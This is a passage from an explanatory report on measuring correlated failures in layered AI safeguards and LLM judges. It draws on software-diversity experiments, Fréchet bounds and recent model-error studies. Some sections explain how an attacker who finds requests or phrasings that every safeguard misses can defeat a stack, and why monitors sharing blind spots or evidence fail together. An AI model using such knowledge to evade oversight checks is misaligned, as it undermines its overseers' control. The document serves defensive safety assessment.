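The programmers' mistakes fit the idea that some inputs are harder to handle correctly better than the idea that programmers made the same error. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when precision is limited, but this shared mistake made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson later found that many coincident failures came from apparently unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. The same kind of input exposed these faults.

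Redundancy still helped. A majority vote among three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, averaged across the possible groups of three, compared with 700 for a single program. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1 in a million. Reliability varied widely between groups, and some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

### The dispute over the experiment

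Defenders of N-version programming objected strongly, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly objected that the experiment had not really used N-version programming. Avizienis called the experiment a "casual programming process" with classroom programmers, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. He and Lyu added that a six-page specification left little room for diverse solutions, whereas theirs at UCLA had 64 pages. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. Their specification was short because it left out how to solve the problem, while the UCLA one prescribed algorithms,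 which they thought made the UCLA programs less diverse.

The critics also said they had obtained different results. Of the 82 faults that the UCLA team removed from its six programs before acceptance, only two were identical. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted faults but had not tested independence, which is a property of failures. They also pointed to a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs that used a method close to UCLA's. That team, which included Kelly, also rejected independence.

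Joseph objected that when two of three versions give *different* wrong answers, the system has not completely failed, because no wrong answer wins the vote. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when it needs one has also failed. Even if Joseph's distinction matters for flight software, it does not apply to AI safeguards that either block or allow a request. Such a safeguard can miss a harmful request only by allowing it, so two safeguards that both miss it give the same wrong answer.

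Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on independence, partly because their claim was narrow. They concluded only that independence failed for the problem they tested, and said that N-version programming might still be worth using. Their programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of their programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree programs.

The experiment is good evidence that keeping the developers of AI safeguards apart does not guarantee independent failures, but it is little help in predicting how large the dependence will be. The tenfold excess, for instance, comes from programs that almost never fail. If two safeguards each miss 10% of requests and fail independently, both will miss the same request 1% of the time. They could reach ten times that rate only if they missed exactly the same requests.

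Dependence between safeguards is easier to measure when their miss rates are high. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable. But if two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests, a benchmark of 1,000 such requests should produce about 10 joint misses under independence and about 32 under the difficulties used above, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

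### From programming errors to attacks

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the covariance formula to pairs of computer intrusion detectors. They warn that the two best detectors do not necessarily make the best pair. Running the detectors on separate machines removes some common causes of failure, and choosing detectors that work differently may remove more. Ideally, a designer who knows what the first detector tends to miss would choose a second that is especially good at catching it. Similarly, an AI developer could train a second classifier on requests that got past the first.

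They also recommend measuring each detector separately on each type of attack, because an overall miss rate isn't enough to predict how a pair will perform. In the example with two kinds of request, suppose a developer tests each safeguard alone and finds that it misses 55% of hard requests and 5% of easy ones. The developer can then calculate the correct joint miss rate, 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25%, without testing the two together. This works only if requests of the same type are almost equally hard for at least one of the safeguards. Otherwise some covariance remains within the types, and the estimate can still be too low.

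The attacker controls the mix of request types. If an attacker learns which requests are hard and sends only those, each safeguard misses 55% of them and 30% get past both. The joint miss rate rises ninefold because both safeguards get worse at once. But phi falls to zero, because all the remaining requests are equally difficult, so a low phi measured on such requests is not a sign of safety.

Antivirus scanners resemble AI safeguards more closely than radar programs do, since they too have to recognise things that people have made to cause harm. In *An experimental study of diversity with off-the-shelf antiVirus engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) tested 32 antivirus products on 1,599 samples of self-propagating malware that decoy computers had collected over 178 days. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues analysed the same data further in *Diversity for Security* and describe the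 gains in detection from using more than one product as significant. In *Comparing Detection Capabilities of AntiVirus Products*, Algaith, Gashi and colleagues tested nine products on 3,605 samples collected over 31 days in late 2013, and included different versions of products from the same vendors.

A second safeguard can reduce misses substantially without being independent of the first. In the example with hard and easy requests, it cuts the miss rate from 10% to 3.25%, which is still more than three times the rate expected if the two were independent. The malware studies used samples fixed in advance, so they cannot show how a pair of scanners would do against someone who keeps rewriting a program until both miss it. The 2009 study tested the products' signature engines, which look for known malicious code, whereas a guard model has to judge what a request means.

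Difficulty should be easier to estimate for AI safeguards than it was for software. Littlewood and colleagues thought estimating it was impractical for a new program, because somebody would first have to write many versions. A developer can run dozens of existing guard models on one benchmark and count how many miss each request. But the share of the dependence that comes from difficulty is still hard to estimate. Yang's estimates for language-model judges range from 32% to 62%, depending on how one measures difficulty and defines a miss.

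Part of the problem is that a request's difficulty is always relative to the safeguards being tested. If they are all guard models built from the same base model, a blind spot in that base model will look like a set of difficult requests. The only way to tell the two apart would be to test a guard model built from a different base model.

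## Bounds on risk when the dependence is unknown

An analyst who cannot name a common cause, has no reliable beta factor and has never tested the safeguards together can still calculate the highest and lowest possible joint miss rates from the separate miss rates alone. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in the 1930s, but George Boole had anticipated them in 1854. Boole understood what follows from assuming nothing about how events depend on each other, although critics often call his treatment cavalier or even wrong (Ferson and Sentz, 2017).

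### The Fréchet bounds

Suppose three safeguards each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful requests. Any request that gets past all three must be among the 100 that the first one misses, so at most 100 can get past all three, which happens if they all miss the same 100. If no request gets past more than one safeguard, none get past all three. The joint miss rate is therefore somewhere between 0 and 0.1. If the safeguards failed independently, it would be 0.001, which is close to the bottom of that range.

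For an AND gate with n inputs, the general rule is

max(0, p1 + … + pn − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all happen) ≤ the smallest of p1, …, pn.

Together, the safeguards stop at most the sum of the shares of requests that each one stops. They reach that sum only when no two stop the same request. The lower bound on risk is the share that remains, or zero if the sum is 100% or more. This bound can be high when the safeguards are weak. If three safeguards each stop 20% of an attacker's requests, together they stop at most 60%, so at least 40% get past all three.

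For an OR gate, the rule is

the largest of p1, …, pn ≤ P(at least one happens) ≤ min(1, p1 + … + pn).

With three events at 10%, that gives 0.1 to 0.3, against 0.271 under independence.

The upper bound at an AND gate depends only on the best layer. If the developer adds seven more safeguards that each miss 10%, the upper bound stays at 0.1, because testing each one alone shows only that it stops 90% of requests, and those could be the same 90% that the first safeguard already stops. Adding a safeguard that misses 1% would lower the bound to 0.01.

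The extra layers may still help, but separate tests cannot show that they do. Risk can reach the upper bound in practice. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one program failed on every input that made another fail.

The bounds also apply to the steps of an attack. An attack that needs five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has about a 3% chance of succeeding if the steps are independent, but the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 50% when the dependence is unknown.

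### Narrowing the range

It often seems safe to assume that the dependence is not negative, meaning that a request that has got past one safeguard is at least as likely as any other to get past the next. The product of the miss rates is then a lower bound, and the range for the three safeguards is 0.001 to 0.1. The assumption must also hold for the third safeguard after both of the others have missed. Positive correlation between each pair is not enough, because there may still be no request that defeats all three.

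That assumption does not lower the upper bound. Lowering it requires evidence about joint misses, and evidence about one pair of safeguards can be enough. In the earlier example, where coded wording defeats both the refusal and the classifier, the two miss 2.65% of requests together. Any request that gets past all three safeguards must get past those two, so the joint miss rate of all three cannot exceed 2.65%, however the reviewer's misses relate to theirs. If a developer measures several pairs, the lowest joint miss rate among them is the upper bound.

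| What the analyst knows, besides three miss rates of 10% | Lowest possible joint miss rate | Highest possible joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.1 |
| Dependence is not negative | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| One pair misses 2.65% together | 0 | 0.0265 |
| Both of these | 0.00265 | 0.0265 |

Separate tests can also lower the upper bound if they break the results down by type of request. Suppose the refusal misses 55% of requests in neglected languages and 5% of everything else, while the classifier misses 55% of requests hidden inside computer code and 5% of everything else. If each of these types makes up a tenth of requests and they don't overlap, each safeguard misses 10% overall. But within every type, at least one safeguard misses only 5%, so at most 5% of requests can get past both, half the 10% bound from the overall rates. If both safeguards were weak on the same type, the breakdown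 would not lower the bound.

### Larger trees and uncertain inputs

For a larger tree, an analyst can find the bounds by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under constraints. Three basic events, for example, have eight possible combinations of happening or not happening, each with an unknown probability. The eight probabilities must add up to 1 and agree with what the analyst knows, such as the 10% miss rates or the 2.65% for one pair. Linear programming then finds the largest and smallest possible total probability of the combinations that cause the harm.

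The number of combinations doubles with each basic event, passing a million at 20 events and a billion at 30. Applying the Fréchet bounds one gate at a time takes less computation. The resulting range always contains the true value, but it can be wider than necessary when the same event appears in more than one place. Suppose the coded wording (W) defeats both the refusal and the classifier on 2% of requests, and other causes defeat each of them on a further 8%. The gate-by-gate range for the probability that both fail is 0 to 0.10. Linear programming gives 0.02 to 0.10 because it accounts for W defeating both.

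The miss rates may also be uncertain. If the analyst knows only that each of the three lies between 5% and 20%, the joint miss rate lies between 0 and 0.2. A probability box can express more than such an interval. It consists of two curves that give, for every possible miss rate, the highest and lowest probability that the true rate is below it. After a small test, for example, an analyst might put the probability that a classifier misses less than 10% somewhere between 60% and 90%. Ferson and Sentz study how to carry these boxes up a fault tree to the top event. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) reviews ways to calculate with them when the analyst knows little or nothing about the dependence.

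Errors in the estimates can be dependent too. If a benchmark is too easy, every safeguard tested on it looks better than it is. Suppose two safeguards fail independently, and each one's true miss rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. If the two rates are unrelated, the expected joint miss rate is 1%. If the two rates are always equal, it is 1.25%.

### Choosing a number between the bounds

A range from 0 to 0.1 is hard to use in a larger calculation, so analysts are tempted to pick a value inside it. The most famous example is the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which pioneered fault trees and event trees for nuclear plants. For failures judged to be loosely linked, the study used the geometric mean of a lower and an upper bound, which is the square root of their product.

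One calculation estimated the probability that three adjacent control rods, which stop a nuclear reactor when they move into its core, would all fail. A single rod failed one time in 10,000. For the lower bound, the analysts assumed independence, which gave 10⁻¹². For the upper bound, they assumed that in 1% of the cases where one rod fails, all three do, which gave 10⁻⁶. The geometric mean of the two bounds was 10⁻⁹. The 1% assumption is a beta factor, and the Fréchet upper bound would have been 10⁻⁴.

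In 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Risk Assessment Review Group, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The panel found the lower bound absurdly low and saw no reason to think the true value lay midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary average of the same bounds is 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times the study's answer.

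The panel also cited data on failures of the whole shutdown system. Operators of a reactor in Germany had found the system inoperable during a test. From that one event in 659 reactor-years, the commission's staff estimated a failure rate, which the panel converted to a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ each time the system is needed. This was four to five times the study's estimate, even though the study had already tripled its figure for some of these accidents in response to comments, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975).

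For the three AI safeguards, the rule gives the square root of 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.01, which looks reasonable. However, each further safeguard that misses 10% would cut the figure by a factor of 3.2, even if no one had tested it with the others. With ten safeguards, the rule gives about three in a million, while the ordinary average of the bounds is still 0.05. *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981) attributes this problem to an implausibly low lower bound, which drags the estimate down further as the individual failure probabilities fall. The paper tries several distributions between the bounds and treats the spread of the answers as a measure of the uncertainty.

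A bad rule for dependence doesn't necessarily make the final risk estimate too low, since other parts of the analysis may err the other way. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report by the contractor Science Applications, concluded that the study's average results were most likely 12 times too high and its error ranges 13 times too narrow. The Lewis panel advised reporting bounds when data are lacking and carrying the uncertainty through to the final result. It added that the bounds must be narrow enough to be useful. For AI safeguards, that usually means measuring the dependence between at least one pair.

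### A safeguard that may be perfect

In one case, multiplying probabilities is justified even though nobody has measured the dependence. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider systems like the one that protects the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. That system has two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

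Call the main channel A and the probability that it fails when needed pA. Call the backup B. Littlewood and Rushby call B "perfect" if it will never suffer a failure that matters for safety, however long it runs. Let pB be the probability that B is *not* perfect. (They set aside broken hardware, which engineers can model separately.)

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. If A fails, the situation was probably a difficult one, which would normally make B more likely to fail as well. But B either contains a fault or doesn't, and a difficult situation cannot change which. With pA and pB known, the two events are therefore independent, and

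probability of system failure ≤ pA × pB.

Suppose A misses 10% of cases. If B has a *miss rate* of 1%, an analyst can safely say only that at most 1% of cases get past both. If B instead has a 1% chance of being *imperfect*, that bound is 0.1%.

Assessors have to estimate pA and pB, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood what the system had to do, which would count against B as well. Littlewood and Rushby represent all such shared doubts by one probability, C, and assume that both channels are useless if the doubts are justified. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × pA × pB. Their example uses 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for pA and 10⁻² for pB, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from C. Lowering both pA and pB to 10⁻⁴ would make their product negligible but only halve the total.

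Littlewood and Rushby choose the value of C by judgement, based on the British practice of not accepting claims below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system. They also describe a method that doesn't need C, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that pB is, can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The total doubt of 15%, the sum of 5% and 10%, is the Fréchet upper bound for an OR gate, so it holds however the two doubts are linked. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, where the assessor's beliefs about the two channels can still be dependent.

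### Could an AI safeguard qualify?

Trained refusal, classifiers, guard models and human reviewers do not qualify, because developers already know that each misses some harmful requests. For these safeguards, pB is 1 and the bound is just pA. Simple safeguards don't necessarily qualify either. The fixed text-matching rules that Yang tested missed 13.4% of harmful actions.

A hard-coded limit on what an AI system can *do* is a better candidate. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices, and the bank's server rejects any transfer above $1,000. The agent cannot change that limit. Engineers could exhaustively check the code that enforces the limit, or even prove it correct. If assessors put the chance of a flaw in that code at 1%, and the agent's other safeguards miss 10% of attempts at a fraudulent transfer above the limit, then the share of attempts that succeed is at most 0.1% plus C.

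The hard-coded limit also protects much better against repeated attempts. If a stack of safeguards has a 0.1% chance of missing each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker who tries 10,000 times is almost certain to succeed. With the limit, even if every other safeguard fails, the chance that any of the 10,000 attempts succeeds is at most 1% plus C, because there is a 99% chance that the limit has no flaw.

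However, the limit is perfect only at stopping single transfers above $1,000. An attacker who wants $50,000 can request 50 transfers of $1,000. If the harm at the top of the tree is "the company loses a large sum", the limit is not perfect, however good the code is. A cap on the daily total would help, but it would also block more legitimate payments. Littlewood and Rushby define perfection by the safety property that matters rather than the detailed requirements, because the requirements are often wrong.

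The rest of the system must not be able to overrule the limit, either. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines on a flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005. The tanks feeding those engines had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate component monitored the fuel levels and could warn of low fuel. But the warning computer ignored that component unless both main fuel computers had failed, and the warning computer wrongly classified one of them as working.

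It is hard to think of any limit that would qualify for a chatbot that might give dangerous instructions, because whether a text is harmful depends on what it means, and nobody has a simple rule for that. The argument works better for access, such as whether an agent can reach a payment system or a laboratory's ordering service. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, similarly recommend a highly assured guard where checking a result is simpler than producing it. They think adding a second, differently built system probably makes the whole much safer but does less to justify confidence, because nobody can assume that the two fail independently.

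The value of pB is also uncertain. Littlewood and Rushby consider 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for thoroughly analysed software, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing probabilities of imperfection.

### Testing the whole stack

A developer can avoid estimating the dependence between safeguards by running the whole stack on harmful requests and counting the joint misses, which are requests that get past every safeguard. If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.001, that chance falls to 5% at 2,995 cases. So about 3,000 representative cases without a joint miss show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.001.

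| Claim to support at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no joint misses | Cases needed with one joint miss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 470 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

To pass reliably, a stack needs a true miss rate well below the target. Its chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a miss is only 5% if the true rate is 0.001, rising to 74% if the rate is 0.0001.

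Running 3,000 requests through a model and a classifier costs little. Human review costs more, but the reviewer sees only the requests that get past the first two safeguards, about 80 of the 3,000 in the coded-wording example. A reviewer who misses 10% of those would let about eight through, which would be clear evidence against an overall failure rate below 0.001. The developer would need to mix the 80 into the reviewer's ordinary work, since people may read more carefully when they know every case is a test.

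The test cases also have to be independent. Three thousand rewordings of 50 requests provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate requests, because a safeguard that detects one wording will probably detect many of the others. Someone also has to judge correctly which answers were harmful. Littlewood and Rushby add that the test cases must be drawn with the same probabilities as in real use. Under those conditions, they think such testing can support claims of failure probabilities as low as about 10⁻⁴.

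### Why a representative sample fails against an attacker

An attacker can make the sample unrepresentative after the test is over. Suppose one unusual phrasing defeats the whole stack and appears in one harmful request in 10,000. A test of 3,000 requests has a 74% chance of not including it. If the stack stops everything else, the developer sees no misses and correctly concludes that the joint miss rate is below 0.001 for requests like those in the test. An attacker who discovers the phrasing can use it in every request.

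The Fréchet bounds have the same weakness. They make no assumption about dependence, but they still rely on miss rates from a particular mix of requests. If an attacker finds requests that each safeguard misses 55% of the time, the upper bound rises from 0.1 to 0.55.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest borrowing the design basis threat, a justified worst case that engineers require a system to withstand. For an AI system, it might specify an attacker's skill, budget and number of attempts. Each test case would then be a whole attack campaign by people who match that description, and running 3,000 of them would be far too expensive. Thirty campaigns without a breach would support only the claim that fewer than about 10% of such campaigns succeed, and only for attackers no more capable than the testers.

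## Experiments on whether different language models make the same errors

A developer might buy a guard model from a different company than the one that made the chatbot, so that it catches what the chatbot misses. Whether that helps depends on how similar the two models' mistakes are. Researchers have studied this by giving many models the same questions and counting the mistakes they share. Nearly all the questions come from exams or grading tasks, and very few involve harmful requests.

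### Picking the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. The data covered 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and 349 models and 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option when both were wrong.

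Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time if they guessed at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, and random guessing would produce a match 12.7% of the time overall. The average pair there matched 42% of the time, and all of the roughly 60,000 pairs matched more often than chance.

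Models' wrong answers are clearly far from random, but these figures can't be used as phi in a harm tree. They cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often both are wrong. Also, two safeguards that can only block or allow always give the same answer when both miss.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) benchmarks models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet all the models were wrong on only 1.6% of questions. Shared errors made the vote less accurate, but a stack of safeguards in which any one can block a request fails only when all of them fail.

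### Adjusting for chance

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a similarity score that allows for this, which they call Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, their agreement on that question is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The score is the average agreement over all questions.

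Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. Suppose each model puts 80% of its probability on the right answer, on average, and spreads the rest evenly over three wrong ones. They agree on the right answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and on the same wrong one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.013, so chance agreement is 0.653. If the two models agree 75% of the time, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28. A similarity of zero means they agree no more often than unrelated models would.

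For safeguards that either block or allow each request, the score equals phi when the two safeguards have the same miss rate and differs from it when they don't. If each safeguard has miss rate p and their joint miss rate is J, they agree on 1 − 2p + 2J of harmful requests, while independent safeguards would agree on 1 − 2p + 2p². The score is then (J − p²) / (p − p²), which is the formula for phi.

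Goel and colleagues then tested whether language models that grade other models' answers, known as judges, favour models similar to themselves. They gave 39 models 8,707 exam questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They measured similarity from the multiple-choice answers, and nine judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher marks were partly deserved, because more accurate models also tend to be more similar to the judges. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

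One judge, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A judge that shares a model's misconception will accept wrong answers caused by it.

More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this by sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model only with models from other developers in its group. They do not claim to have found the cause of this correlation. If the trend continues, upgrading a guard model could lower its miss rate while raising its phi with the chatbot it guards.

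### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Developers often combine several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. To see how much correlation spoils this, suppose n judges have errors with the same variance, v, and every pair has correlation rho. The sum of their errors has n variance terms of v each and n(n − 1) covariance terms of rho × v each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

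(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × rho).

With m independent judges, the variance of the average would be v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × rho).

As n grows, m approaches 1 / rho, so at a correlation of 0.4 no panel is worth more than 2.5 independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven companies as judges of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The average correlation (phi) between judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1%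 of the time.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the vote did worse than the best judge by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average phi to 0.456.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges by giving each of five small open-weight models two prompts. The judges had to pick the better of two answers in the RewardBench benchmark. The average correlation between their errors was 0.206, so by the formula the ten judges were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 independent judges, which is also the figure the paper reports.

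These effective numbers measure how noisy a panel's *average* is, so they should not be used as the number of safeguards in a harm tree. In the earlier example of three safeguards with a phi of 0.4 for every pair, the effective number is 1.67 whether all three miss together on 4.6% of requests or on none. Yang's count of equivalent independent layers avoids this problem because it is calculated from the joint miss rate.

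Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem more often than the correlations between pairs of models predicted. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs predicted 2.1%, and a version that fitted every pair separately predicted 2.3%. The prediction was accurate for two models but fell further short as Chen added more.

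Chen attributes the result to a few problems that every model gets wrong, which pairwise correlations cannot reveal. That is plausible, but 17 problems is a small number, and mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern. Either way, an analyst who needs the joint miss rate of five safeguards should count the cases that all five miss.

### Does changing vendor help?

Using models from different developers or with different architectures usually reduces the correlation a little. In Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face data, two models from the same developer matched on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same architecture 7.6 points more often. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered much more there, with models matching 13.5 points more often if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

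Other studies compare error correlations directly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models from five families on judging whether claims were true. The table gives its result for one type of probe, which reads a model's verdict from its activations.

| Study and task | Same company or family | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
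| Chen, mixed exam questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, comparing answers | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

In each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. The same-company figure from Hossain and colleagues covers only three Gemini models, so it is weak evidence about other vendors.

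Even the largest drop in the table barely changed how often both models were wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found that two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With another type of probe, the rate was slightly higher for models from different families (8.9%) than for models from the same family (8.4%), partly because two families each had only one model, which was relatively inaccurate. Without those families, the rate was 8.4% in both cases. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more from testing particular pairs than from checking who made the models.

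Mixing strong and weak models reduced correlation more than mixing vendors did. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues' six frontier judges had an average correlation of 0.44 with one another and 0.07 with the small open-weight judges. The next table uses the formula for phi, with the average error rates and correlations, to estimate how often two judges would both be wrong.

| Pair of judges | Error rates | Correlation | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong |
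|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two frontier | 11%, 11% | 0.44 | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Two open-weight | 34%, 34% | 0.20 | 11.6% | 16.0% |
| One of each | 11%, 34% | 0.07 | 3.7% | 4.8% |

These figures are rough because they use averages over several judges, but they show why neither correlation nor accuracy is enough to choose a pair. The two frontier judges have the most correlated errors, yet they are wrong together a third as often as the two open-weight judges. If either judge can block, replacing one frontier judge with a much weaker model seems to do no harm and may help slightly, but the weaker model would probably raise many more false alarms. Its errors also count in a majority vote. The three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 93.3% of the time, while a mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5%.

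A developer could also choose models by how differently they write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much more two models' answers could be compressed together than separately, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. Models whose answers had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally accurate groups. The method needs no answer key, so it could help narrow down candidates before testing them more thoroughly.

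### Probes, decision models and shared evidence

Two models can reach the same answer by different internal routes, so a probe might be more independent than a second language model's written verdict. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by comparing the models' own yes-or-no verdicts with probes they had trained to recognise true statements. They set both to accept the same share of claims.

Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims when judged by their outputs, and 9.1% when judged by the probes. The formula for phi splits each figure into the rate expected under independence and an excess due to correlation. The independent part fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, but the excess fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes did better because they were more accurate, even though their errors were at least as correlated as those of the outputs. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because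 they were trained on labelled examples and the outputs were not.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The check found 30% to 78% of the shared errors in outputs, depending on the dataset. It cannot find cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and a model trained to be consistent will mostly make that kind of error.

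Language models also shared errors with a different kind of judge, called a "decision model", which gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three ordinary language-model judges on 5,003 grading decisions. The language models also made 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors and 86.5% of the Decider's, compared with about half if the errors had been independent.

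Developers want to use decision models as a cheap first check and send only uncertain cases to a language model, which cost at least 16 times as much in these tests. Even with the best possible cut-offs, this arrangement beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Perplexity made the Decider by further training a Qwen language model, so it is not really a different kind of system, and the result is weak evidence about rule filters or other checks that do not use a language model.

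Judges can also fail together because they all read the same bad evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of agents voting on whether to delete a database that a monitoring service wrongly reports as idle. If every agent relies on that service, one fault can mislead them all, even if there are many of them and they come from different developers. The paper calculates the smallest number of faults that could reach enough voters to approve the action, which is one when five voters share a single source and three votes are needed.

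He and Yu simulated agents voting on unsafe actions. They used no language models and instead programmed how likely each voter was to be misled, so the results follow from their assumptions. The agents approved unsafe actions in 97.3% of trials when three voters representing copies of one model shared a faulty source, and in 96.8% when the voters represented three different models. With separate sources, the figure was 6.7%, even though all three voters represented the same model. The logic is sound and applies directly to a harm tree, where the shared monitoring service should be a basic event under every voter's branch. How often real models would notice the fault is still unknown.

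### Shared difficulty and doubtful answer keys

Models could make the same errors because they learned from similar data, or because some questions are hard for any system. The reason doesn't matter for estimating the joint miss rate of two existing safeguards, but it does for fixing the problem, because a guard model trained on different data would help only in the first case.

Kohli tried to separate the two explanations by sorting items into three groups according to how much the human annotators disagreed. Shuffling each judge's errors within a group preserves the effect of this difficulty but removes any other link between judges. The average phi fell from 0.391 to 0.060, which suggests that difficulty explains little of the correlation between judges' errors. However, the groups are based on difficulty for people, and some questions that people find easy may be hard for every language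 model.

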